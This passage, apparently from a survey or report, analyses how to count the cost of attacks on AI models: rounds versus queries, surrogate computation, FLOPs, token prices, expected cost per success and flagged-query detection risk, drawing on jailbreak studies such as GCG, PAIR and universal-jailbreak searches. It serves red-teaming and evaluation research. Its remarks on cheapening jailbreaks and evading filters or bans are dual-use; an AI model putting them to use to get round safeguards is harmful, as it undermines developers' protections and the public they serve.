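Two attacks that make the same number of target calls can still differ in how often the attacker has to wait for a reply. Suppose a filter flags inputs longer than a hidden threshold, which has 1,000 possible values. Each query tests one length, and the label shows only whether that length exceeds the threshold. An attacker who sees each reply before choosing the next length can find the threshold by binary search, which takes ten queries in ten rounds.

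An attacker who has to send every query at once needs 999 queries, one for each gap between neighbouring positions. If a gap goes untested, the positions on either side of it produce identical replies, and the attacker can't distinguish them.

With two rounds, the attacker can send 31 evenly spaced queries, which narrow the range to at most 32 positions, and then 31 more to test every gap that remains. This makes 62 queries. For $r$ rounds, the number is approximately

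$$N \approx r\left(1000^{1/r}-1\right).$$

Most of the saving comes from the second round, which removes 937 of the 999 queries.

Fewer rounds can save time, depending on how long each one takes. If a round takes time $t$ and the provider accepts $\rho$ queries per unit of time, the total is roughly

$$T \approx r\,t+\frac{N}{\rho}.$$

The table shows this for one-second replies and a limit of 1,000 requests per minute, which Anthropic lists for several models in its lowest standard tier. The last column is for batch jobs, which cost half as much. Anthropic says most batch jobs finish within an hour, and the table allows an hour for each.

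| Rounds | Queries | Time with one-second replies | Time with batch jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 61 seconds | 1 hour |
| 2 | 62 | 5.7 seconds | 2 hours |
| 3 | 27 | 4.6 seconds | 3 hours |
| 5 | 15 | 5.9 seconds | 5 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 10.6 seconds | 10 hours |

The ten-query search uses the fewest queries but is not the fastest in either case. With quick replies, a three-round search takes the least time, because sending all 999 queries at once runs into the rate limit. With batch jobs, sending all 999 at once is fastest, and the ten-query search takes ten hours.

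Published attacks differ just as widely in how many rounds they need. In the set-up that He and colleagues used, PAIR needed 100 rounds to make 100 target calls, and TAP needed at most ten. Best-of-N could send all 100 calls in one round, since its variations don't depend on earlier replies. But it could not then stop at the first success, so it would use 100 calls on every goal instead of the average of 27.4.

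An attacker who waits for replies can also learn from them. Kaneko and Baldwin's fixed attacks, which ignored what earlier replies revealed, gained little or nothing from richer replies. But a long series of similar queries may attract attention, and the provider can block the account between rounds.

### When extra queries can't replace rounds

In the threshold search, sending all the queries at once takes about a hundred times as many as choosing them adaptively. In other cases, no realistic number of queries makes up for having fewer rounds. Cryptographers therefore treat adaptive and non-adaptive attackers as separate threats. In a chosen-input attack, the attacker picks inputs to an encryption or decryption device and studies the outputs.

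Suppose a device with a secret key answers the input 0 with a secret 128-bit string, and reveals the key to anyone who sends that string back. An adaptive attacker needs two queries. A non-adaptive attacker, who has to choose every input in advance, can only guess the string, and a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about $3\times10^{-30}$. A single figure for the number of queries needed to break the device is therefore meaningless unless we also know whether the attacker is adaptive.

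In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a common way of using RSA encryption. His attack needed a server that revealed only whether a decrypted message had the right format, which is a hard label. It chose later inputs based on earlier replies and could recover a secret message with roughly a million inputs. Cryptographers now usually expect public-key encryption to withstand adaptive attackers.

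Research on encryption doesn't always use "non-adaptive" the way research on attacks on AI models does. In encryption, the term often describes an attacker who can use the decryption device only before seeing the encrypted message they want to read. Each query during that time may still depend on earlier replies, so the attacker could use many rounds. The word alone therefore doesn't show how many rounds a security guarantee covers.

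### What to report

A study should report target calls, requests and rounds separately. Target calls should include refusals, other failures, repeats and turns that the attacker later discards. They should also include queries used only for checking, such as asking the model to compare two prompts or resending a successful prompt to see whether it works reliably. The request count should include automatic retries. The number of rounds is the length of the longest chain in which each query depends on the previous reply.

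If one reply answers several questions, or one training job returns many losses, a study should report the number of answers or losses as well as the number of queries. It should count replies from a substitute model separately. If a study used human testers, it should say whose queries it left out and give the total with and without them.

An attacker who ran the two-round threshold search as two batch jobs would report 62 target calls, two requests and two rounds.

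## Should the attacker's own computation be added to the count?

A count of target calls includes only the target model's computation. The attacker may also run surrogate models, a language model that writes prompts, or a judge, and an attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients without sending any queries. Some of this work replaces queries, so an attack can have a low count because most of its computation runs on the attacker's own machines.

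### Moving the work to local models

Suya and colleagues measured how many queries surrogates can save in attacks on image classifiers. ODS-RGF, an existing attack, uses four surrogates to choose which changes to a picture it tests on the target. Its inventors found that it needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. For each picture, they prepared an adversarial example on the surrogates, sent it to the target, and ran Square Attack only if that example failed.

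| Attack | Use of the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Choosing which changes to test | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid | Preparing the first picture to send | 100% | 117 |

The average of 117 queries probably doesn't describe a typical picture. The prepared example must have worked immediately for most pictures, while the rest needed a full run of Square Attack. If those runs took 2,317 queries on average, only about 5% of the pictures needed one.

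The hybrid attack cut queries twentyfold, but it cut total computation by less. A forward pass runs an input through a model and produces its output. To get a gradient, the attacker also needs a backward pass, which traces how each part of the input affected the output and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Ten gradient steps on each of four surrogates would take as much computation as 120 forward passes. If the surrogates are as large as the target, the hybrid attack needs the equivalent of about 237 forward passes in total, including its queries to the target, or roughly a tenth of the original 2,317.

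This assumes that suitable surrogates already exist, as they do for ImageNet. Otherwise, the attacker may have to copy the target by querying it. Suya and colleagues mention a method that needs at least four million queries to copy a classifier of small CIFAR-10 pictures. If surrogates save 2,200 queries per picture, the attacker would have to attack about 1,800 pictures to make up for those four million queries. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different classifiers, but it shows why researchers should report how the attacker got the surrogates.

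### Running time

Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time alongside queries, and compare two label-only attacks to show why. BayesOpt chooses each query carefully using a statistical model of the replies so far, which grows with every reply and makes the attack very slow and memory-intensive. RayS needs very little local computation to choose its queries. BayesOpt succeeded more often when the number of queries was small, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same running time. An attacker who wants to avoid notice might therefore choose BayesOpt, while one with unlimited access to a model in an encrypted enclave would be better off with RayS.

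Counting local steps has the same problem as counting queries. Researchers usually compare attacks prepared entirely on surrogate models by giving each the same number of steps. With equal steps, the attack MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but its steps were nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had equal time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

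However, running time depends on the hardware. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on a single machine to keep their times comparable, but a laboratory with newer chips would get different times. Counting arithmetic operations instead avoids this problem.

### The cost of one step

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the cost of jailbreaks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computation performs. For a language model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, a forward pass costs approximately

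$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL,$$

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. They add up this cost for the target, any attacker model and the judge.

Ehghaghi and colleagues count one step of the GCG attack as one query, the same as a single prompt from the JailBroken attack. JailBroken puts the request into a template picked at random from a set of eight strategies. GCG needs the model's weights. It adds a short string of tokens to the request and changes the string step by step. In each step, it computes one gradient to shortlist promising changes, tests 128 of them on the model, and generates a reply to the best one.

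The table shows the computation needed for one step against a model with 8 billion parameters, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs). It assumes 250 tokens for the reply, 100 for each tested prompt and 2,000 for the judge's input, which are mid-range lengths from the experiments. The judge also has 8 billion parameters.

| Part of the step | GCG | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.8 | 0 |
| Testing 128 changes | 204.8 | 0 |
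| Target's reply | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Judge | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Total | 245.6 | 36.0 |

By this calculation, a GCG step takes 6.8 times as much computation as a JailBroken step. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that, on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3, GCG needed an average of 59.3 TFLOPs per goal to succeed on half the goals, and JailBroken needed 9.2. These totals don't fit the paper's own formulas, because every goal takes at least one step, and a single step of either attack should take about four times the reported total. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but the ratio of the two totals is 6.4, which is close to 6.8. The ratios are more trustworthy than the totals because the discrepancy affects both attacks by about the same factor.

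The ratio depends heavily on the judge, which accounts for 32 of JailBroken's 36 TFLOPs. Without it, a GCG step would take 53 times as much computation as a JailBroken step. JailBroken uses the judge only to decide when to stop, and an attacker who reads the replies doesn't need one. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) include a judge only if it is part of the attack, which is a better rule. They also count the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. The JailBroken formula in *Risk Under Pressure* includes only the reply, so using a longer template doesn't raise the count.

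### Same number of queries, different amounts of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful goals. They also tested PAIR, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the prompts. The table shows the average computation per goal, in TFLOPs, that each attack needed to succeed on half the goals.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
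| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after further training on preferred answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

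On the base version of Tulu 3, all three attacks succeeded on every goal within ten queries, so their success rates at that limit are identical. On the final version, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half the goals. Against the safety-trained Qwen3, JailBroken needed about five times as much computation for the hardest kind of harm as for the easiest.

The extra safety training raised the cost of attacking Qwen3 with PAIR by 43% and with JailBroken by 16%, but it made GCG attacks easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used only natural-language prompts, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

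"Not reached" means only that the attack had still fallen short after ten steps. Boreiko and colleagues allowed GCG up to 500 steps and tested 512 changes at each step, for a total of 200 times as many changes as in the ten-step run. The ten-step result therefore shows little about what GCG could achieve with more computation.

A larger model takes more computation to run, whether or not it is harder to attack, which also affects the comparison by model size. From the smaller to the larger Qwen2.5 model, the FLOPs needed rose twentyfold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects much better against GCG. With the same token lengths as before, a GCG step takes about five times as many FLOPs on the larger model, so only a factor of about four comes from needing more steps. A JailBroken step takes just 10% more FLOPs, because the judge accounts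 for most of the computation, so that attack needed about 2.5 times as many steps. The increases for the two attacks therefore differ much less in steps than in FLOPs.

### How many queries is a gradient worth?

A shared unit lets us compare attackers who have the weights with those who don't. With the weights, computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes. For the pictures in the 2018 experiments, estimating the complete gradient from scores takes 268,204 queries, even if all directions share one baseline query. Estimating the gradient therefore takes about 89,000 times as much computation as computing it directly, and that computation happens on the provider's machines.

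Attackers rarely need the full gradient. The 50-query estimates in the 2018 attack captured, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of the gradient's squared length, yet the attack succeeded on nearly every picture.

Comparing whole attacks gives a much smaller difference. An attack that accepts any wrong class commonly uses ten gradient steps, which take about as much computation as 30 forward passes. Suya and colleagues found that such attacks fool the local models almost immediately. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack needed 134 queries per success with the same goal, or 134 forward passes. The classifiers and settings differed, but these figures suggest that each gradient step replaces only about 13 queries for an attacker who just wants a misclassified picture, compared with the 268,204 needed to obtain the gradient itself.

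Text works differently because an attacker can't change a token by a small amount. GCG uses its gradient to predict the effect of replacing each token in its string with every other token in the vocabulary. A string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow about two million replacements, and testing them all through an interface that returns scores would take two million queries. Because the predictions are approximate, GCG then tests 128 replacements on the model. These tests account for 83% of the computation in the step above, and the gradient for 2%. An attacker who can see the relevant scores but not the weights could run the same kind of tests, but without the gradient to help choose which replacements to test.

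Even the shortlist may not be much of an advantage. Boreiko and colleagues compared GCG with PRS, an attack that makes random replacements and keeps those that raise the probability of the desired opening. Without their filter, PRS succeeded on an average of 89% of goals across ten open models, compared with 28% for GCG, and needed less computation. GCG did worse despite having more information, as happened in some of the earlier comparisons between interfaces, so the result reflects the quality of the two attacks more than the value of a gradient. PRS also started from a prompt that people had already written, and its FLOPs don't include that work.

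### Prompts that cost nothing

Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes working jailbreaks from a ready-made list would be counted as using zero FLOPs. They argue that such prompts are of limited value because developers will probably patch newer models against them. Tests by He and colleagues provide some support for this. Eight fixed templates succeeded on 86% of goals against one open model but only 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, although that model might have resisted them even without a patch. Until developers patch a published prompt, anyone who finds it can use it with almost no computation.

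One way to include preparation is to divide it among its uses. If preparing a prompt costs $F$, the prompt serves $n$ goals, and each use costs $c$, then the cost per goal is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

Suppose the preparation takes 34,000 TFLOPs, the median that Boreiko and colleagues report for PRS against Llama 2 7B without a filter. If an attacker uses the resulting prompt once, all of that computation counts toward one goal. If the same prompt works for 1,000 goals, each goal's share is 34 TFLOPs, slightly less than one JailBroken step. Reporting only $c$ therefore gives the computation needed by people who copy the prompt, and adding all of $F$ to a single goal gives the computation needed by the person who found it.

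The formula doesn't account for the work of writing templates by hand. Someone may have spent weeks on the wording used by JailBroken, but that time can't be converted into FLOPs. The low figures for JailBroken therefore cover using its templates but not inventing them.

### The dispute over FLOPs

The main argument for FLOPs is that they put very different kinds of work on one scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues add that the choice of chip, software and batch size can change running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder. Researchers can also convert FLOPs into energy, time or money once they know the hardware or the contract. Some also want to compare attackers with defenders, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* examines which side will gain the advantage as both get more computation.

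*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses the same unit to compare four kinds of attack. For each kind, it fits a curve that rises with computation and then levels off. Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to be more efficient than those that optimise them mathematically. PAIR's advantage over GCG in *Risk Under Pressure* fits this pattern.

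Boreiko and colleagues also used FLOPs but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. PRS and GCG both had higher average success rates than PAIR, which averaged only 13%. The conflict probably comes partly from what each study measured, since GCG can be inefficient at first and still succeed more often after hundreds of steps. PRS also combines mathematical search with a handwritten template, so it doesn't fit clearly into either group. Even with a shared unit, the ranking of the attacks depends on how much computation they get and which versions the researchers choose.

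He and colleagues object that nobody outside the provider can measure the FLOPs of a closed model. If such a model uses between 50 and 500 billion parameters for each token, then by the formula above, an exchange of 1,000 tokens takes between 100 and 1,000 TFLOPs. This uncertainty doesn't affect a comparison of two attacks that only send prompts to that model, because the unknown size cancels out and leaves only the token counts. But it matters if one attack replaces ten of those exchanges with a local search that takes 2,000 TFLOPs. The search could take twice as much computation as the exchanges it replaces, or only a fifth as much.

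They also object that a single total combines resources that can't fully replace one another. An attacker who has reached the provider's query limit can't get another query by buying more chips, and two attacks with equal FLOPs can carry very different risks of being blocked. Their own rule therefore keeps attacker calls in a separate total.

Local computation can replace some queries, as the four surrogates did for image classifiers, but how well it does so varies greatly. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3 8B. The prompts worked on 15% of the goals in one set and 6% in another. On the first set, the success rate levelled off after the first few steps, so more work on the small model would probably have added little. No fixed rate for converting local FLOPs into target calls could therefore describe both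 this attack and the ones on image classifiers.

Equal amounts of local computation can also differ in usefulness. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, a study of more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, found that more capable models are better attackers. Two attacking models with 8 billion parameters use the same amount of computation per token, even if one writes much better prompts.

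Reporting each component separately avoids several of these problems. For a model with known weights, a study can list FLOPs for the target, the surrogates, the attacker model and the judge, as in the table for one step. A reader who thinks the judge shouldn't count can then subtract its FLOPs. For a closed model, the study can report target calls and tokens, and give FLOPs only for what the attacker runs locally.

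Researchers also disagree about whether a model is safer when attacks on it require more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that raising the computation an attack needs can protect a model as effectively as making attacks fail more often. They take the idea from cryptography, which measures a system's strength by the work needed to break it. Boreiko and colleagues warn that high computation requirements can create a false sense of security. They tested two types of filter that reject prompts containing improbable text. One type uses how often pairs of tokens occur in ordinary writing, and the other uses the probability that the language model assigns to the text. PRS, adapted to each type, succeeded on 62% of goals in both cases. But its median computation was about 234,000 TFLOPs against the filter based on the language model, 4.5 times as much as against the filter based on token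 pairs. A researcher with limited computation might have stopped too early and concluded that the filter based on the language model was stronger.

The filter that takes more computation to break does protect against an attacker whose computing budget lies between the two figures, but 234,000 TFLOPs is only enough to run about 17 million tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model. Breaking a well-designed cryptographic system takes more computation than any attacker could perform, so the required computation is a sufficient defence by itself. A factor of 4.5 gives much weaker protection, and a more efficient attack could remove it.

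## What does a query cost in money?

Outsiders can't measure the FLOPs behind a closed model's reply, but they can look up its price. Providers of language models charge by the token, so the price of a query depends on how much text the attacker sends and how much the model writes. OpenAI applies a separate rate to each type of token and adds up the results:

$$C = p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{cache}}\,n_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}},$$

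where each $n$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ the price of one. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from an earlier request, such as a long opening shared by every prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill hidden reasoning as output, so customers pay for text they never see.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10, $1 and $50. A query to Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply therefore costs 0.8 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output. The table gives the price of 10,000 queries in dollars.

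| Each query contains | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, 20-token refusal | 16 | 20 |
| 1,000-token prompt, 500-token reply | 280 | 350 |
| The same, sent as a batch job | 140 | 175 |
| The same, not batched, with 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning | 2,280 | 2,850 |
| 50,000-token prompt, 500-token reply | 4,200 | 5,250 |
| The same, with 49,000 of the prompt tokens cached | 378 | 840 |

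For Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive query in the table costs about 260 times as much as the cheapest. GPT-6 Astra costs more than twice as much as Claude Fable 5.2 when most of the prompt is cached, and 25% more in every other row.

Storing the shared text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's page. That adds less than a dollar here. The caching and batch discounts can be combined. Anthropic's rate card for the older Claude Fable 5.1 lists cached input at $0.25 per million tokens, or half that in a batch job.

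In a conversation, the customer pays for the earlier turns again with every new one. Without caching, a conversation of 20 turns with 100-token prompts and 500-token replies uses 116,000 input tokens and costs 1.33 dollars on Claude Fable 5.2. Twenty separate prompts of the same length, with replies of the same length, would cost 0.42 dollars. The rate can also rise for very long prompts. OpenAI doubles the input rate for the whole request when a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, so a prompt of exactly that length costs 2.72 dollars and one with 1,000 more tokens costs 5.46 dollars.

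A refusal usually costs little because it is short, but it costs more if the model reasons first. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that makes a model reason about the whole conversation before each reply. Under attack, the model wrote an average of 687 tokens of reasoning before refusing. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, the reasoning alone for 10,000 such refusals would cost about 275 dollars.

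Converting queries to money is much simpler when a service charges per call. At Clarifai's 2018 rate, 10,000 predictions cost at least 18 dollars, regardless of what the pictures showed or how much information the replies contained. Language-model providers charge this way for some extras, such as Anthropic's web searches, which cost 10 dollars per 1,000 in addition to the tokens. With a flat price and no free allowance, ten times as many queries cost ten times as much. With token prices, the larger number of queries can cost less. For example, 10,000 short refusals from Claude Fable 5.2 cost 16 dollars, while 1,000 queries that each use 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost 228 dollars.

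Some researchers therefore report tokens. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and plotted each one's success rate against its average tokens per query. PAIR and GTA often succeeded but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, which had competitive success rates. A "query" in that study is one harmful request from the test set, which an attack may try several times, so the tokens per query can cover many calls to the target model. Converting a token total into dollars also requires a breakdown by token type, because a million tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 can cost from $0.20 to $40 depending on the type.

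### Expected cost per success

Most attempts fail, and the attacker pays for those too. If attempts are independent, each costs $c$ and each succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. The expected cost per success is therefore

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

Dividing total spending in a test by the number of successes gives an estimate of the cost per success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for reporting this figure alongside success rates. Irregular tests how well models carry out hacking tasks, so the model is the attacker's tool, not the target, but the arithmetic is the same. In one task, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at 3.81 dollars each, or 224 dollars per success. In another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at 40.18 dollars each, or 965 dollars per success. Many attackers can afford 224 dollars, even though a 1.7% success rate might sound reassuring.

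The successful runs cost an average of only $2.87 in the first task and $7.15 in the second, because the model stops when it reaches the goal. A study that counted only those runs would understate the cost of a success by factors of 78 and 135, respectively.

An expected cost is an average, and about 37% of attackers who spend that amount will still not succeed. A 95% chance of success takes roughly three times as much money. The estimate can also be very uncertain when it is based on few successes. A rate of 4.16%, for example, matches one success in 24 runs. If it came from those runs, the 95% confidence interval for the cost would be about $190 to $38,000.

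Miah and colleagues use the same formula with effort in place of dollars. They divide the attacker's average effort per goal by the success rate, measuring effort in whatever unit suits the attack, such as turns, attempts or rounds of revision. They then divide the result for the defended model by the result for the undefended one. The units cancel, leaving the factor by which the defence increases the effort per success. This factor ranged from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks.

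The largest factor, 122, is the least certain because that attack succeeded on only two of 120 goals against the defended model. One more success would have reduced the factor to about 81. The factors also leave out any change in the price of a turn, which would rise if the provider billed for the added reasoning.

### When attempts are not independent

Dividing the cost per attempt by the overall success rate can mislead if some goals are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt costs one dollar and succeeds 10% of the time on half the goals and 0.1% of the time on the rest. An attacker who tries every goal once pays about 20 dollars per success, but one who needs a particular goal, and doesn't know which kind it is, pays 505 dollars on average.

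The tests by Miah and colleagues show signs of such differences. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that made up to ten attempts per goal, succeeded on 67.5% of goals within three attempts against an undefended Llama model. If every attempt at every goal had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded on 97.6% within ten. The actual figure was 90.8%, so the attack failed on nearly four times as many goals as that assumption implies. Learning from earlier failures would have the opposite effect, raising the success rate within ten attempts.

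A failed attempt can also end the attack. Irregular gives the example of a skilled group attacking one particular system, where a failure can alert the defenders and permanently close that route. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of closing the route. The attacker then has only about a 17% chance of ever succeeding, however much it spends. Across many such targets, the average is still 100 attempts per success. Expected cost is therefore a suitable measure for an attacker who will accept any of many targets, but it can be badly misleading for one who has a single target.

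### The price of a reusable jailbreak

The most complete dollar estimates for jailbreaks come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that tested four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompt designs that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They built 1,000 candidates by combining known components at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand.

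| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 chosen candidates | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | no estimate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | no estimate |

The last column is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, counting any candidate that worked in at least one domain. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. None of the candidates worked in biology against Grok 4.5.

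Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find just one jailbreak in a given domain. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. The survivors face a longer test of 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The estimate is

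$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\bigl[8+s\,(103-8)\bigr]\cdot\frac{n}{W}\cdot R,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, $s$ the average chance of surviving the first test, $n$ the number of candidates and $W$ the number expected to pass both tests. $R$ is a correction for near-duplicates.

In the domains where the researchers found jailbreaks, this puts the estimate for a single jailbreak at 102 to 206 dollars for Grok and 307 to 581 for Gemini. Without the short first test, the attacker would give every candidate the full test, and the estimate for Grok in chemistry would rise from 102 to 719 dollars. Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini in both this estimate and FAR.AI's summary, but the order of the domains changes. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain in the summary, at 24 dollars per jailbreak, and the most expensive of the four in the estimate, at 206.

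The correction $R$ may be part of the reason. It compares working candidates by the share of components they have in common. If ten equally good candidates each share half their components with every other, $R$ is 5.5, which makes the estimated cost 5.5 times as high as for ten unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. But the attacker in their model picks candidates at random, so would find the first working one just as quickly either way. The correction seems better suited to measuring how many separate weaknesses a developer has to fix.

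### When nothing works

With no successes, dividing by their number gives no estimate, but the failures still limit how common working candidates can be. If a share $p$ of all possible candidates works, the chance that $n$ random ones all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such candidates work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one candidate gives a lower bound, in dollars, on the average cost of finding one that works. Some attackers will spend less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within the first 100.

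Timm and colleagues report a lower bound of 14,200 dollars for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. This is hard to reconcile with the formula. The random search on Grok cost about 3,700 dollars for at least 40,000 attempts, or at most nine cents each. At that price, trying 334 candidates on eight requests each would cost about 240 dollars, and giving all of them the full test would cost about 3,100. The bound also hardly changed when the researchers varied the first test between zero and 30 requests. The price per attempt they assumed is unclear, so the 14,200 dollar figure is weak evidence about any one model.

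Any bound like this also depends on the tester's choices. For the same model, testing twice as many candidates without success would double the bound, while requiring 99% confidence instead would lower it to about $9,200.

Judge errors can also hide successes. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful replies that people identified, and 33% in biology. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the required 75%. But strong jailbreaks may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and ten passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Separate filters also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and nearly all of those to Gemini, so the lack of biology successes against these two models probably reflects real protection too.

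### Labour, tools and free access

All these figures cover the cost of tokens but not labor. The hand-chosen candidates worked about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. An attacker with the expertise to choose candidates this well would spend much less on tokens, but that expertise takes time to acquire or money to hire. At 100 dollars an hour, 35 minutes of skilled work costs as much as the tokens for an average Grok jailbreak.

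In longer tests, labour can be the main cost. The 1,736 hours that testers spent on the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system would cost about 87,000 dollars at an assumed wage of 50 dollars an hour. The testers' 198,000 queries would cost about 5,500 dollars at 2.8 cents each, the price of the ordinary exchange in the first table.

Building the tools also adds to the cost. FAR.AI's attacker starts with a finished toolkit, and Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without it, the figures show relative difficulty but not an absolute price. An attacker can pay less than the list price for tokens. Anthropic gives new users a small amount of free credit and negotiates discounts with large customers, and someone using a stolen account pays nothing. Bans raise the cost if the attacker has to buy new accounts.

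### When only the price changes

Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per input or output token than Claude Fable 5.1. If an attack needed the same number of tokens on both, breaking the newer model would cost 20% less, even if its safeguards were equally strong. The faster version of Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as the standard one, so it would look twice as secure against the same attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra for every type of token. If two equally robust models had those prices, one would cost five times as much to break as the other.

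Irregular argues that a lower price really does change the risk, because many more people can afford an attack when its price falls from $100,000 to $1,000. The danger to the public does increase, but the lower price doesn't show whether the safeguards have become weaker. Irregular therefore suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. If a study gives input, cached and output tokens separately, with the date and the prices, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

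FAR.AI's results allow part of this separation even without token counts. Finding a jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini as on Grok. The random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok, and the remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from the higher cost of running the search on Gemini.

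## What does a query cost in risk of detection?

A refused query often costs little at list prices, but it can be the most damaging kind for the attacker if it brings them closer to losing an account. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) therefore argues for counting flagged queries separately. These are queries that the defender's system classifies as bad, which may lead to throttling, review or a ban.

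Their main example is a social network that filters uploaded pictures. The attacker wants to post a forbidden picture and alters it until the filter lets it through. An upload that passes costs almost nothing, while one that the filter catches may count against the account. They write the total as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number of flagged ones, $c_0$ the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flag. Only the filter's decision matters. If the filter mistakenly catches a photograph of a puppy, that query is flagged, and if a forbidden picture gets through, that query is not.

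### How many queries are flagged

Debenedetti and colleagues measured both numbers for label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated each picture's original class as the one that triggers a flag. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reduce the change to the picture to a set size.

| Attack | What it keeps small | Total queries | Flagged queries |
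|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any pixel value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change to any pixel value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. These attacks work close to the decision boundary, and a small random step from the boundary is about equally likely to end on either side. Binary search also puts about half its queries on the flagged side.

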